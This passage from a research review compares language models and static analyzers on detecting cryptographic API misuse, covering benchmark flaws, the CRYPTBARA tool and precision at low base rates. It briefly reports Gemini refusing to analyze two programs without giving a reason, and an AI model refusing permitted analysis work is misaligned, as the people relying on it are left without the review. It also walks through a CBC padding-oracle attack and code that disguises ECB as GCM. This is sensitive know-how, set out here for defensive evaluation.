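The benchmark's labels contain errors too. When Xia and colleagues checked the models' unexpected alerts, they confirmed unintended misuses, such as keys that were too short, in 26 of the 184 hand-written programs.

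### Wrong cryptographic knowledge

All five models raised false alarms about Java's standard way of making a key:

```java
KeyGenerator keyGen = KeyGenerator.getInstance("AES");
SecretKey key = keyGen.generateKey();
```

The models reported that `KeyGenerator` relies on an insecure random number generator by default. Java gives it a secure one, so a developer who acted on the alert would replace sound code. Four of the five models also called AES-128 unsafe because of its key length. The biclique attack is a theoretical weakness, but it is only about four times faster than trying all 2^128 keys, and Xia and colleagues call it an impractical concern. Some reports even criticized the strength of SHA-256.

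With the open prompt, GPT-4 flagged a program using RC4 for lacking secure padding. RC4 is a stream cipher, which encrypts data byte by byte and needs no padding. Gemini recommended extra measures to keep an RSA public key confidential, though public keys are meant to be public.

Different models often made the same mistakes, and Xia and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained the same poor examples. If so, asking a second model to confirm an alert wouldn't help much with these mistakes. The self-check, which asked the same model again, did help by removing many of the claims about `KeyGenerator`.

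Incorrect information about cryptography can also lead a model to approve insecure code. Firouzi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo a client-server program from Stack Overflow, and the model recommended CBC mode. CBC hides repeated blocks but doesn't detect tampering, which matters when a server decrypts whatever it receives. The receiver computes each plaintext block as P_i = D_K(C_i) ⊕ C_{i−1}, so an attacker who changes a byte of C_{i−1} changes the corresponding byte of P_i.

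Suppose the server's response reveals whether a message's padding was valid. The attacker sends C_i as the last block and tries up to 256 values for the last byte of the block before it. When a value g produces valid padding, the decrypted byte is almost always 1, the code for one byte of padding. If the byte the attacker varied was c in the original ciphertext, the secret plaintext byte is g ⊕ 1 ⊕ c. The attacker then repeats the process for the other bytes, without needing the key.

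GPT-3.5-turbo made a similar error in approving PKCS#1 v1.5 padding for RSA. In the known attack on that scheme, the attacker also sends altered ciphertexts and learns from how the server responds.

Firouzi and colleagues dealt with both errors by telling the model that these practices were forbidden. Like the rules in static analyzers, this instruction ignores context. It works for servers, but it also makes the model flag CBC where no attacker can submit altered ciphertexts.

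Some of the listed mistakes are debatable. Firouzi and colleagues criticize GPT-3.5-turbo for recommending PBKDF2WithHmacSHA1, which derives keys from passwords using SHA-1. SHA-1 is weak because attackers can construct collisions, but PBKDF2WithHmacSHA1 doesn't depend on collision resistance. Chen, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards Precise Reporting of Cryptographic Misuses* (2024) that in 2020 the US standards body NIST still approved SHA-1 for HMAC, the building block used here. GPT-3.5-turbo also accepted the cipher Blowfish, which CryptoAPI-Bench lists as weak but CogniCrypt's rule for `KeyGenerator` allows, so either answer would have contradicted one of the two sources.

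### Misread code

Path-insensitive reading caused 63.1% of the misreadings. In the RC2 program from the previous section, for example, it triggers an alert for the weak cipher on the first line, although AES replaces that cipher before any encryption happens.

CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt make this mistake by design. A method with n independent branches can have 2^n paths, so analyzers often merge the paths to save time and assume the cipher could be either RC2 or AES. The language models had no such design constraint, but GPT and Gemini models sometimes described the replacement correctly and still recommended removing the first, insecure call. The benchmark counts this as a false alarm, but the advice is reasonable because a later edit to the condition could bring RC2 back into use.

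Most of the errors in this category came from one family of programs in CryptoAPI-Bench, which create an insecure object and then replace it. The published shares imply about 80 such false alarms, and the benchmark has only 20 path-sensitive programs, so the five models must have been wrong on most of them. Real code seldom creates an insecure object just to replace it, and a benchmark without these programs would have given a very different breakdown of errors.

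Misleading names can also cause model errors. Firouzi and colleagues describe a safe program that used CBC although its class name contained "EcbInSymmCrypto". GPT-3.5-turbo identified the mode correctly but flagged the inconsistent name as something that could lead to vulnerabilities.

Hallucinations were rare by comparison. They mostly appeared on larger programs, where Gemini, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama sometimes produced nonsense that the self-check did not catch. Gemini also refused to analyze two programs and gave no reason.

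### Why static analyzers raise false alarms

Chen and colleagues traced false alarms from three static analyzers to bugs in the tools, sensible rules poorly translated into checks, and rules that were too strict. They ran CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt on 3,489 open-source Android apps, and CryptoREX on the firmware of routers and similar devices.

One bug in CryptoGuard affected this ordinary code, which opens a password-protected store of keys:

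```java
KeyStore ks = KeyStore.getInstance(KeyStore.getDefaultType());
ks.load(stream, pwd.toCharArray());
```

CryptoGuard wrongly reported "jks", the default key store type, as a hardcoded password. The error arises because CryptoGuard analyzes an intermediate form of the program that reuses temporary variables, and one variable first holds the store type and later holds `pwd`. Tracing back from `load`, the tool finds the line that assigns `pwd` to the variable. It should stop there, but it continues to the earlier assignment and treats the store type as another source of the password.

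Chen and colleagues fixed this bug and ran CryptoGuard again. Of its 972 alerts about constant keys and passwords, 599 (61.63%) had been false because of the bug alone. The same was true of 1,438 of its 1,510 alerts (95.23%) about low iteration counts in password-based encryption.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict the 98.61% precision that CryptoGuard's developers reported, because the two teams examined different code and different versions of the tool. The developers inspected their Apache alerts by hand but not their Android alerts. A later version of CryptoGuard used a new release of Soot, the library that produces the intermediate form. Before that release, a separate bug often stopped the tool from tracing values through objects' fields. With the new release, that tracing worked more often, which also triggered the reused-variable bug far more often.

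Other bugs caused CryptoGuard to miss misuses. In the version that Chen and colleagues tested, one check overwrote another, so the tool never examined whether `checkServerTrusted` could reject a certificate. The fourth example at the start leaves this method empty. The rule against short RSA keys only worked for even key lengths, so a 1,023-bit key raised no alert.

Some false alarms came from checks that didn't match the purpose of the rule. CogniCrypt requires every initialization vector to come from a secure random generator. This makes sense for encryption, but decryption has to use the vector that the sender chose. Chen and colleagues found at least 280 false alarms of this kind. The security plugin for SpotBugs already makes an exception for decryption, so the fix is not difficult. CryptoGuard flagged elliptic-curve keys shorter than 512 bits, a length roughly as strong as 15,360-bit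 RSA. This threshold caused 16 of its 30 alerts about short public keys.

The rules themselves caused the remaining false alarms. Java has no separate method for encrypting a single AES block, so libraries that implement more secure modes call ECB to do it. Google's Tink library does this, and analyzers flag it. CryptoGuard also raised 9,042 alerts about non-cryptographic random generators. Chen and colleagues judged 2,602 of them harmless, including alerts about screen animations and a media player's shuffle function.

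Some standards and file formats require weak cryptography. An old OpenSSL format for encrypted private keys uses a single round of password strengthening, so a library has to do the same to read those files. Microsoft's login protocol NTLM requires MD5, RC4 and DES in ECB mode. Support for NTLM in one widely used web library caused 233 of CryptoGuard's 716 alerts about weak ciphers and ECB.

Chen and colleagues deliberately hand-checked frequent alerts and alerts that seemed likely to be false, so their samples don't give an overall false-alarm rate. The figures for the reused-variable bug are more reliable because they come from running the corrected tool on the whole collection.

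### Misuses that static analyzers missed

Apache DeltaSpike, a library of extensions for Java applications, contains a home-made method for turning a password into an AES key. Condensed, it looks like this:

```java
byte[] pwdHash = secureHash(password);   // hashes the password once
byte[] key = Arrays.copyOf(pwdHash, 16);
return new SecretKeySpec(key, "AES");
```

All three static analyzers that Xia and colleagues tested missed a weakness in how DeltaSpike derives an encryption key from a password, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both reported it. A standard key derivation function repeats its computation thousands of times to slow down password guessing. Without that repetition, an attacker who obtains the encrypted data can test each guess with a single hash. The analyzers look for this problem by checking the iteration count that a program passes to Java's standard function, which DeltaSpike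 never calls.

In Apache Druid, a database for analytics, the difficulty was a value assembled from parts:

```java
this.name = name == null ? "AES" : name;
this.mode = mode == null ? "CBC" : mode;
this.pad = pad == null ? "PKCS5Padding" : pad;
this.string = StringUtils.format("%s/%s/%s", this.name, this.mode, this.pad);
```

The result is "AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding" unless the caller chooses something else. The models worked out the joined string, but the analyzers did not and raised no alert. Xia and colleagues call the resulting configuration vulnerable, but CryptoAPI-Bench treats the same string as the safe replacement for RC2. The analyzers missed a real vulnerability only if an attacker can send Druid altered ciphertexts and observe the response.

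Static analysis can also be made to handle such strings. *A Cryptographic API Misuse Detection Method Based on Intermediate Representation Simulation* (He, Zhan and Nie, 2026) presents ParamScope, which extracts the statements that produce a value and simulates running them. ParamScope recovered parameter values with 97.31% precision on public datasets and found about 27% more misuses than CogniCrypt in real Android apps.

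The models also did well on conditions that only appear to check something. One test program from MASC contains this certificate check:

```java
if (!(null != s || s.equalsIgnoreCase("RSA") || certs.length >= 314))
    throw new CertificateException("Error");
```

Java passes the name of a key-exchange method as `s`, so `s` is normally not null. The first comparison is then true, which makes the whole expression in parentheses true and its negation false. The program therefore never throws the exception and accepts every certificate. Models detected dummy logic of this kind in five test programs, and none of the analyzers did.

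Models could also use a program's purpose to dismiss alerts. CryptoGuard and SpotBugs each flagged 14 harmless uses of `java.util.Random`, which GPT-4 and Gemini correctly dismissed. GPT-4 also cleared a SHA-1 call in ManifoldCF, a program that feeds documents to search engines, because it used the hash for things like identifiers or checksums, not signatures or passwords. That reasoning is good for checksums but weaker for identifiers, since an attacker may gain something by giving two items the same identifier, as in the Beego case.

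### The key kept for TomEE

The hardcoded key in Apache Meecrowave, which GPT-4 first reported and then dismissed as a matter of compatibility, is harder to judge. Xia and colleagues print the code in this shortened form:

```java
transformers.put("Static3DES", new ValueTransformer() {
    // compatibility with tomee
    private final SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec("hard-coded bytes", "DESede");
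```

"DESede" is Java's name for triple DES, an old cipher that applies DES three times. GPT-4 withdrew its alerts about both this cipher and the key.

There is a good case for the withdrawal, because Meecrowave needs the same key as TomEE to read values that TomEE encrypted, and its developers can't replace the key without breaking that function. Chen and colleagues would probably count an alert here as ineffectual, as they do when a standard leaves developers no choice. A static analyzer would report the key at every scan, even though the developers would continue to ignore the alert.

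But GPT-4's stated reason doesn't show that the code is safe. A key can exist for compatibility and still be the only thing protecting a password. Meecrowave is open source, so anyone can read the key and decrypt any value protected with it. The comment explains why the developers included the key, but not what administrators encrypt with it. If a detector relies on comments, a careless or malicious programmer could also suppress its warnings by writing one.

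GPT-4 was therefore right that the key was intentional, but it should not have dropped the finding entirely. It would have been more useful to report that the key is public, that compatibility with TomEE requires it, and that nobody should rely on it to protect secrets. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that static analyzers attach a low-confidence label to alerts in code that implements a known standard.

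### Which errors better models should remove

Errors from path-insensitive reading should be among the first to disappear, because all the necessary information is in the file. Firouzi and colleagues got GPT-3.5-turbo to avoid most of them just by changing the prompt. False claims about `KeyGenerator` and AES-128 should also become rarer, because the correct answers are in public documentation.

There seems to be no comparable study of the cryptographic alerts of a 2026 model, so the evidence on whether knowledge errors persist is indirect and comes from code that models write. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) reports on 1,080 Java programs from each of two models, which received only a task description. Of GPT-5.5's 1,019 valid programs, 36.6% contained a detected misuse, compared with 58.5% for the older Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5.5's misuses were concentrated in key derivation,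 key storage and TLS sockets, and none were detected in asymmetric encryption, digital signatures or random number generation. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) found that models writing Rust repeat familiar human misuses and call library functions that don't exist.

These results show that newer models still misuse cryptographic APIs when writing code, but they are weak evidence about how well the models detect misuse. A model may write a shortcut that it would flag when reviewing code. Some of the detected misuses may also be false alarms, given what Chen and colleagues found about detectors.

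Research on other vulnerabilities suggests tools still misread code in large projects. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested static analyzers, specialized tools built on language models, and the coding agents Codex (with GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (with Sonnet 4.6). They classified the causes of 5,896 false alarms from these tools, using Codex for most of the labelling and checking samples by hand. In 3,734 cases the tool misjudged the role of a statement in the program, and in 861 it failed to track what happened across several functions. None of the vulnerabilities were cryptographic, and the totals mix old and new methods, so they don't give an error rate for the agents.

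An agent that can open other files has an advantage over the models Xia and colleagues tested, which were given one class at a time. It could look up an unknown method, read a configuration file or, as Xia and colleagues did, check TomEE's source. It could also read the NTLM specification to find out why the code uses DES.

Other facts may not be written down anywhere the agent can look. Source code doesn't show whether an administrator has stored a database password under Meecrowave's public key, or whether people who would send altered ciphertexts can reach a company's server. A more capable model could flag that its verdict depends on such a fact, but someone who knows how the program is used would still have to supply it.

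## How far test cases resemble real code

A benchmark score applies to real software only if the test programs are sound and resemble the code developers write. CryptoAPI-Bench, the source of most published scores for language models, meets neither condition fully, and some of its problems affect language models and static analyzers differently.

### Defects in the test programs

Many of the benchmark's class names reveal the answer. `UntrustedPRNGCase1`, for example, contains an untrusted random number generator. Language models read these names, unlike static analyzers. Firouzi and colleagues seem to have kept the original names, because GPT-3.5-turbo commented on the class that is named for ECB but uses CBC. That name also ended in "Corrected", a hint that the program was the safe version. Xia and colleagues replaced the names with neutral ones.

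Names that suggest an answer don't always help a model. The RC2 program, which the benchmark counts as safe, is in a class named `BrokenCryptoABPSCase4`. This name may have caused some of GPT-3.5-turbo's false alarms on path-sensitive programs, but not all of them, since models made the same mistake after Xia and colleagues changed the names. GPT-3.5-turbo also read an iteration count of 1,020 correctly and then reported it as less than 1,000, possibly because the class, as Xia and colleagues print it, is named `LessThan1000IterationPBE`. Neither team ran the same model with and without the original names, so the size of the effect is unknown.

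Labels also go out of date. CryptoAPI-Bench counts the program with 1,020 rounds of password strengthening as safe, but recommended counts have risen considerably since 2017, and Xia and colleagues consider that program potentially insecure today. If a detector followed current advice and flagged it, the benchmark would count that as a false alarm. The OWASP Benchmark had a worse error. It treated DES in ECB mode as secure until someone reported the mistake in March 2020, as Ami, Marsden and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutation-based Evaluation of Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors*.

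Some labels were wrong from the start. CryptoAPI-Bench counts this program as a misuse:

```java
Random random = new Random();
int x = random.nextInt();
System.out.println(x);
```

The program only prints the number, so the number doesn't need to be unpredictable. The test still labels the code as misuse, so a model that correctly calls it harmless is marked wrong, while an analyzer that flags every use of `Random` gets credit for a detection.

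Xia and colleagues removed cases like these and repeated tests of the same misuse, leaving 154 of about 181 hand-written misuses from CryptoAPI-Bench and MASC. Masood and Vargas Martin used a version of CryptoAPI-Bench with all 144 of its original misuses, on which GPT-4o-mini led CryptoGuard by 2.8 points of F1. That lead is small given that Xia and colleagues removed about 15% of the hand-written misuses.

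CryptoAPI-Bench is also missing some labels. The models raised unexpected alerts on 112 of its programs, including the 26 in which Xia and colleagues confirmed unlabelled misuses. Another 15 programs did something impractical, such as loading a key store from a web address, and seven created cryptographic objects without using them. The other alerts were suggestions for strengthening the code. A detector that finds an unlabelled misuse loses precision if the program is counted as safe.

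The benchmark also leaves out some common mistakes. Firouzi and colleagues found no tests for programs that request a cipher without naming a mode, and so get ECB by default, or that reuse an initialization vector. GPT-3.5-turbo recognized the ECB default in snippets from Stack Overflow, but its benchmark score does not reflect this. Ami and colleagues found the ECB default in three major projects, Apache Ignite, Apache Hive and the Azure SDK for Java. GitHub's code scanning rules at the time did not flag it.

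### Test programs in the training data

A model may also have seen the public test programs during training. Firouzi et al. and Xia et al. thought this was unlikely to have affected their results, mainly because the labels are in separate files and the models' responses seldom repeat them. Firouzi et al. added that the question needs more investigation.

The argument that the answers are in separate files is weak, because the original class names reveal much of the answer in the code. Looking for repeated labels in a model's output isn't a strong test either, because the labels average three words and a model that had learned which programs were unsafe would probably explain the problem in different words.

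A more direct test is to search the training data for the benchmark's code. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports such a search for 83 software engineering benchmarks, using near-duplicate detection and manual checks. On average, 2.8% of the samples in Java benchmarks had leaked, but some benchmarks had much higher rates. StarCoder-7b, a code model, succeeded on its first attempt 4.9 times as often on leaked samples as on the others, though some of that difference could be because the leaked samples were easier. The low average is only partly reassuring about CryptoAPI-Bench, because some leakage came from including a benchmark directly in the training data.

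GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended before CamBench appeared in 2022, so memorization can't easily explain its high score on the CamBench cases. Memorization probably explains little of the model's score on CryptoAPI-Bench either. A 2026 model, however, could have trained on any of the five benchmarks, so testing one fairly would require new cases.

### How developers write these calls

To study how cryptographic code appears in real apps, Olaiya and Nadkarni decompiled 20,508 Android apps that control connected devices or link them to other services. They extracted 140,431 uses of two Java methods. Of these, 118,749 were uses of `Cipher.getInstance`, which selects a cipher from a fixed set of names. The other 21,682 were versions of `checkServerTrusted`, the certificate check, which developers can write however they like.

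To choose which ones to read, the researchers gave each a complexity score:

S = tanh(log d)

For a cipher call, d is the number of elements in the argument, such as strings, variables and method calls, and for a certificate check, it is the number in the method's body. The score takes the logarithm of d, which compresses large counts, and then the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which keeps the result between −1 and 1. An empty call or method scores −1, and a single string such as "DES" scores 0. The published scores match a base-10 logarithm, so three elements give 0.44 and 33 give 0.91.

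The score measures size rather than danger. Olaiya and Nadkarni used it to group similar calls so that their sample would include the rare, complicated ones. They drew a separate sample for each of the 55 different scores among the cipher calls, but the certificate checks had 339 different scores, so they grouped those into bands 0.1 wide. The top band contains every method with 30 or more elements, so they sampled the most complex checks most coarsely. They read 3,599 cipher calls and 2,105 certificate checks by hand, 5,704 in all.

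They sorted what they found into two taxonomies with 96 categories. The taxonomy for cipher calls has 15 basic ways of supplying the cipher's name, such as a variable or a method call, and 29 combinations of them. The taxonomy for certificate checks has 30 basic forms and 22 combinations. Because the samples overrepresent unusual code, the researchers then searched all 140,431 uses for each form. Their search counted only clear matches, so the totals are lower bounds:

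| Form | Uses found |
| --- | --- |
| Cipher name written as a plain string | 60,060 |
| AES key wrap, an algorithm for encrypting keys | 1,487 |
| Cipher name built from single characters of another string | 858 |
| Cipher given as an object identifier | 174 |
| Cipher name encoded or encrypted in the source | 15 |
| Certificate check with an empty body | 7,417 |
| Certificate check that tests only the expiry date | about 1,020 |
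| Certificate check that only logs the certificates | 63 |

About half the cipher calls give the name as a plain string, much like the simplest benchmark programs. Even a plain string can be hard to interpret. Some apps request the cipher "1.2.840.113549.3.2", which is the object identifier (a standardized number for an algorithm) for RC2, so a rule that searches for "RC2" won't match it.

Other apps get the name from native code, which is compiled from C or C++ and stored outside the Java program:

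```java
Cipher.getInstance(requestTransform(1));
public static native String requestTransform(int i);
```

The native method returns a cipher name that specifies CBC mode if it is passed zero and ECB mode otherwise. The app always passes 1, so it always uses ECB, but neither mode appears in the Java code. Olaiya and Nadkarni found this pattern in five apps. They saw no performance reason for it, because calling native code just to fetch a string slows the program down.

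The strangest common form displays a secure mode and uses an insecure one. The apps do this in a single expression, which is easier to follow when split into steps:

```java
String shown = "AES/GCM/NoPadding";
char first = (char) (shown.charAt(4) - 2);
char second = shown.charAt(5);
char third = (char) (shown.charAt(6) - 11);
Cipher.getInstance("AES/" + first + second + third + "/NoPadding");
```

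GCM is a secure mode that also detects tampering. The code turns "GCM" into "ECB" by moving G back two places in the alphabet and M back eleven. In other apps, the developers used GCM to encrypt the name of an ECB cipher, so that a reviewer sees only the secure mode.

Certificate checks can also look more useful than they are. One version calls a second method and throws an exception with the message "Certificate not trusted. It has expired" if that method fails, but the method is empty, so it never fails. A check of the expiry date alone accepts any unexpired certificate from an attacker. Some apps search the certificate for a particular company name, which an attacker can copy into their own certificate.

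Olaiya and Nadkarni consider many of these forms deliberate attempts to evade detection, and they reported 161 apps to Google as containing potential backdoors. Code that turns GCM into ECB is hard to explain innocently. The motive is less clear when an app only assembles a name from odd fragments, because tools that disguise an app's code to hinder copying can produce similar results. The counts also don't show how many developers made these choices, because one library can appear in many apps.

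Olaiya and Nadkarni treat AES key wrap as vulnerable because Java's documentation lists its mode as ECB. This seems too strict, because key wrap encrypts the data in several linked rounds and includes an integrity check, so it doesn't have ECB's usual weakness. They did not test whether the misuses were exploitable.

The forms seem typical of Android more broadly. The researchers found no new forms in 2,728 calls from 409 apps unrelated to connected devices, or in a sample of 3,459 uses of two other Java interfaces, one for keys and one for checking server names.

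### What the detectors missed

Olaiya and Nadkarni then built small test apps for 23 of the basic forms, using insecure values from the apps they had studied. They ran six detectors, none of which was a language model: CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt, SpotBugs, CodeQL, Semgrep and MobSF.

| Best result from any detector | Forms | Uses in the apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected the misuse | 5 | 38,965 |
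| Gave a partial or misdirected warning | 6 | 7,161 |
| Could not handle the form | 12 | 12,876 |

About half the forms caused every detector to fail, but those forms make up only 22% of the 59,002 uses. That total excludes most of the ordinary calls with a plain string, and the same forms make up about 9% of all 140,431 uses. A call written in one of these forms can select a secure cipher, so these uses are not necessarily missed misuses.

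CogniCrypt did better than the table suggests. For four of the twelve forms, representing 7,092 uses, it reported that it could not analyze the code instead of silently skipping it, so a developer would know to inspect the call. CryptoGuard missed even the empty certificate check, the most common form in that group. Chen and colleagues had traced a failure of this kind to one of CryptoGuard's checks overwriting another.

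Seven of the twelve forms are certificate checks, including checks that only log the certificates or test the expiry date. A language model might do well on these, since the whole problem is often visible in one short method. Models had already recognized dummy conditions in MASC's certificate checks. Base64-encoded cipher names, another of the twelve forms, also seem detectable. Native code would be harder, because a model would need access to the compiled library and a way to read it.

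Even people with access to the whole app struggled to identify a cipher when its name was set outside the call. In one group of 368 calls, many of which got the name from another method, Olaiya and Nadkarni identified the cipher in only 21. They stopped tracing a value after two levels of calls, or when it came from the network. Of the 21 ciphers they identified, 20 were vulnerable. They suggest using language models to work out such values or to rewrite unusual calls more simply for a static analyzer, but they test neither idea.

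### Whether detectors should cover odd variants

Some tool designers have argued that a detector needn't handle code such as `"DE$S".replace("$", "")` because it is too contrived to appear in real software. Ami and colleagues interviewed maintainers, who differed on when to cover such code. The designers of Xanitizer, a commercial analyzer, wanted to detect whatever static analysis could easily compute, common or not. The CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt teams would cover an odd variant if someone found it in real code. GitHub's team would cover one only if it was also common.

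A limit is reasonable because extra analysis takes time and can produce more false alarms, and a developer who wants to evade a detector can always invent another disguise. Most disguises are also rare. For example, the 858 calls that build a name from single characters make up 0.7% of the cipher calls. A team checking its own code for honest mistakes would miss little if its detector ignored such disguises.

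Such code does exist, though. Ami and colleagues found real examples for all but two of the 19 flaws they had discovered in detectors, including some in Stack Overflow posts. One developer described several attempts to get a faulty certificate check past Google Play's review, including one that used the same dummy condition that MASC tests. An app store or a company buying software can't assume the programmer is honest, and makers often advertise detectors for security audits.

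Some variants are also easy to cover. CryptoGuard's maintainers accepted a patch that made the tool recognize "des" in lower case. Where the analysis would be too demanding, as with native code, a detector could report that it could not determine the cipher, as CogniCrypt does, which would be enough to get a reviewer to look.

### What a benchmark lead predicts

A detector that scores high on CryptoAPI-Bench without flagging everything can recognize well-known misuses in short Java programs. This is useful because many real cipher calls are just as simple. A lead of a few points is much weaker evidence that one detector will do better than another on a large codebase.

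In the results from Xia and colleagues, some models ranked differently on hand-written programs than on Apache code. With the guided prompt and the self-check, DeepSeek-Coder had a recall of 0.81 on the hand-written programs, Gemini 0.79 and CodeLlama 0.71. On the Apache code, CodeLlama came first of the three with 0.72, followed by DeepSeek-Coder with 0.70 and Gemini with 0.64. The Apache differences amount to only a few misuses, too few to show that CodeLlama was better, but its large deficit on the hand-written programs did not carry over. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo kept first and second place, so a large lead may be more likely to hold on real code.

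Static analyzers can also fail on real projects for reasons that small test programs never reveal. Ami and colleagues found that CryptoGuard skipped any class whose package name ended in "android", which excluded the main code of the LinkedIn and LastPass apps. CryptoGuard also read only part of large Android apps, which store their code in several files. When Andersson and Monperrus evaluated Go tools, the research tool Gopher failed to analyze 75 of 328 projects and CodeQL failed on 27.

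Tools may differ in what they look for. All four Go tools are supposed to detect predictable random numbers in security code, but Gosec raised 2,517 such alerts, Snyk Code 17, CodeQL 14 and Gopher none. Gosec flags calls on a fixed list, while CodeQL raises fewer alerts because it checks whether the number reaches a cryptographic function. A benchmark that labels every use of a predictable generator as a misuse would favor Gosec's approach, although most of its alerts may be harmless.

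Agreement between tools is better evidence, but it doesn't show whether an alert matters. Andersson and Monperrus checked five TLS alerts that all four tools had raised and found them all correct. Three of the tools also flagged the same five short keys, but four of those were in mock or example code unlikely to reach production.

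## Experiments that combine program analysis with a language model

Combined detectors use program analysis, which can trace a key through many files, and a language model, which can often infer the key's purpose. They differ mainly in which component makes the final judgment. In some, program analysis collects evidence and a model determines whether it amounts to a misuse. In others, a model writes rules for an analyzer to apply, or reviews alerts that an analyzer has raised.

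### How CRYPTBARA divides the work

Cho and colleagues presented CRYPTBARA in 2025. It checks Python code, where a call can be ambiguous because a variable can hold any type of object. For example, `update()` may pass data to a cipher or to a hash function, and a tool has to find where the program created the object to determine which.

Program analysis searches the code for uses of 204 cryptographic classes and functions from popular Python libraries. For each call, it traces how the program created the object behind it, where the arguments came from, which values are constants and which chain of functions leads to the call. It also records what the program does with the result, but only for one step.

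CRYPTBARA uses GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from July 2024, to judge whether code contains a misuse. The model receives the code, the traced facts and 11 written rules, which cover weak ciphers, short keys, weak hash functions, insecure modes, hardcoded keys, weak random generators, predictable seeds, fixed initialization vectors, fixed salts, low iteration counts and missing protection against tampering. The prompt includes the instruction "Do not assume that the code must contain a misuse" and excludes problems outside the rules. CRYPTBARA submits each prompt five times and takes the majority answer.

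Here is a condensed version of an example from the paper:

```python
SALT = b'12345678'

def derive_key(password):
    return hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac('sha256', password, SALT, 1000)

def encrypt_data(key, plain_text):
    cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)
    return cipher.encrypt(plain_text)

def handle_request():
    key = derive_key(b'secret')
    return encrypt_data(key, b'Encrypt me'.ljust(16, b'\x00'))
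```

No single function shows the whole problem. `encrypt_data` uses ECB mode, but it takes its key as a parameter, and that key may be secure. `derive_key` uses a fixed salt and only 1,000 rounds, but its password also comes from outside the function. Only `handle_request` contains the fixed password.

The program analysis starts at `cipher.encrypt` and traces `cipher` back to `AES.new`, where it finds ECB mode. It then traces `key` to the caller, from there to `derive_key`, and then to the constants `b'secret'` and `SALT`. With these facts and the rules, the model can conclude that the program always derives the same key. Anyone who reads the source can compute that key, so adding rounds wouldn't help.

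Cho and colleagues also describe a function that returns "default key" when the user enters nothing. They argue that existing tools may follow the data but miss the risk in such a fallback. However, CryptoGuard's slicing was designed to catch the same pattern in Java, as in the earlier `defaultkey` example, so this isn't a limit of static analysis in general.

### Rules helped more than traces

The main test used 636 files from PyCryptoBench, a public benchmark of mostly short Python programs. Of these, 96 contain a misuse and 540 are safe. Cho and colleagues varied what GPT-4o-mini received:

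| Input | Misuses found (of 96) | False alarms (of 540) | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code alone | 70 | 1 | 83.83% |
| Code and traced dependencies | 65 | 2 | 79.75% |
| Code and rules | 89 | 7 | 92.71% |
| Code, rules and dependencies | 94 | 7 | 95.43% |

The dependencies alone didn't help. Cho and colleagues suspect that the model struggled to interpret so much detail without rules. This is plausible, because a trace can show that a program passes 1,000 to `pbkdf2_hmac` as the number of rounds, but not that 1,000 is too few. CRYPTBARA's rule sets the minimum at 100,000. The traces also added little because the test files were short, so the model could often see where a value came from just by reading the file.

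Adding the traces reduced the number of hits by five without the rules and raised it by five with them. Differences this small could be partly chance. Cho and colleagues also changed the style of the prompt between settings, and only the full version asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may account for some of the last improvement. The traces should matter most in large projects, but the ablation (the test that removes parts of the design one at a time) covered only the benchmark.

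The rules made the model more likely to find misuses, but also more likely to raise false alarms. All seven false alarms in the full setting were on files that imported a risky library, such as Python 2's `md5` module, without misusing it. Checking whether the program ever calls the imported code would remove these errors.

When given only the code, GPT-4o-mini flagged just one safe file in 540. In the test by Masood and Vargas Martin, the same model had flagged all 498 safe programs from the OWASP Benchmark. The two tests used different languages and programs, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap, but GPT-4o-mini clearly doesn't always flag everything.

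The choice of model affected the results more than the traces did. Given the full prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo scored an F1 of 70.06% and Llama 3 70B scored 42.65%. Both were below Cryptolation, a static analyzer for Python, which scored 73.68% with no false alarms. GPT-3.5-turbo found all 48 misuses that involved a poor choice of algorithm, while Llama 3 found only five. However, GPT-3.5-turbo found none of the 24 misuses that involved settings such as salts and initialization vectors.

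CRYPTBARA is also slow. It took 56 seconds per file on an Apple M2 computer, although the files averaged only 54 lines. Tracing accounted for 41 seconds and the five model calls for 15.

### Results on files from real projects

Cho and colleagues built a second test set from fixes in more than 20 Python projects. They took files from before each fix as examples of misuse and files from after it as safe examples, then checked the safe ones by hand because some fixes had left the code insecure. This produced 26 files with a misuse and 21 without. The last row below shows the score for flagging every file:

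| Detector | Misuses found (of 26) | False alarms (of 21) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRYPTBARA | 21 | 3 | 87.5% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| Cryptolation | 18 | 7 | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| Flagging everything | 26 | 21 | 55.3% | 100% | 71.2% |

CRYPTBARA found three more misuses than Cryptolation and raised four fewer false alarms. The result is promising, but 47 files are too few to determine the size of the advantage. Cryptolation found 13 of the 15 misuses involving keys and randomness, while CRYPTBARA found 11, but Cryptolation also raised five false alarms in that category to CRYPTBARA's one.

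All five misuses that CRYPTBARA missed were patterns its 11 rules didn't cover. The combination therefore still has a weakness of static analyzers: somebody has to anticipate the misuse. This is partly a design choice, because the prompt forbids the model to report anything outside the rules. Relaxing that instruction might recover some of the missed cases, but it could also bring back the general advice that caused so many false alarms in other tests.

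CRYPTBARA also found previously unknown misuses in popular GitHub repositories, but such a scan doesn't measure recall, since nobody knows how many it missed.

### What happens when misuse is rare

More than half the files in the second test set contain a misuse. In a codebase where misuses are rare, the same detector would have much lower precision, because there is far more safe code on which it can raise false alarms. If a share p of calls are misuses, a detector with recall r that wrongly flags a share f of safe calls has:

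precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

On PyCryptoBench, CRYPTBARA found 97.9% of the misuses and wrongly flagged 7 of 540 safe files (1.3%). On the files from real projects, it found 80.8% of the misuses and wrongly flagged 3 of 21 safe files (14.3%). In a codebase with 100 misuses among 10,000 cryptographic calls, the PyCryptoBench rates would mean about 98 misuses found and 128 false alarms on the 9,900 safe calls. The rates from real projects would mean about 81 misuses found and 1,414 false alarms.

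| Source of the rates | Misuses reported | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyCryptoBench | 98 | 128 | 43% |
| Files from real projects | 81 | 1,414 | 5% |

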